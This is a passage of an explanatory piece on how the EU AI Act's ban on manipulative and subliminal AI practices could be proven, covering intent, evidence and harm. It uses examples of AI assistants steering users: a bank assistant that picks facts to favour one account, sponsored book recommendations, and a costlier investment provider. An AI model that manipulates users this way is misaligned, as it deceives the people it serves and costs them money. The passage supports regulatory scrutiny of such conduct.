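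- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) add that there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

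Under the guidelines, subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness and can influence a decision by bypassing a person's rational defences. But the ban also applies when people know that someone is using such a technique on them and still can't resist it. Evidence that users noticed the technique would therefore not automatically clear a company.

Evidence that users failed to notice an assistant's influence would not prove that the influence was subliminal. Ana can read every word her bank's assistant writes, but she doesn't notice that it selects facts to favour one account. A court might regard that selection as deceptive or manipulative, but not as subliminal. A hidden advertisement raises the same question, since the user sees the brand but not the payment behind it.

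Lawyers may also disagree about whether intent is required. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines require that the company intended significant harm if the case rests on purposefully manipulative techniques. That is hard to reconcile with the article, which covers a technique's effect as well as its aim. Recital 29, in the Act's introduction, also says that intent to cause significant harm is not necessary if such harm results. If intent did matter, audits and experiments could not establish it, so a regulator would need the company's instructions, training goals or internal messages.

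| What a regulator has to show | Evidence that could help | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A prohibited technique | Audits of replies, searches of logs, the assistant's hidden instructions | Replies alone don't reveal purpose |
| That people were unaware, if the case concerns subliminal techniques | Questions about noticing, compared with a control arm | Missing a lean is not the same as being unable to perceive a technique |
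| A decision people would not otherwise have made | A randomised holdout or an experiment with opposite leans | The result applies to a group, not to a named customer |
| An impaired ability to decide | Tests of whether people change their choice once they have the missing facts | No agreed level counts as "appreciable" |
| Significant harm | Bank records, or choices with a better option fixed in advance | Small stakes in experiments may not reflect real losses |

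The third row is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the article refers to distorting the behaviour of a group as well as a person. An average effect could therefore be relevant even though nobody can say which customers it influenced.

Harm may be the hardest condition to meet. The e-book shoppers who chose a sponsored title lost little, if anything, so that kind of steering would probably fall outside the ban, however few of them noticed it. In the index-fund experiment, choosing the worse provider cost people a few pence. But that provider charged six percentage points more of the final value, so someone whose investment had grown to £50,000 would lose about £3,000 by choosing it.
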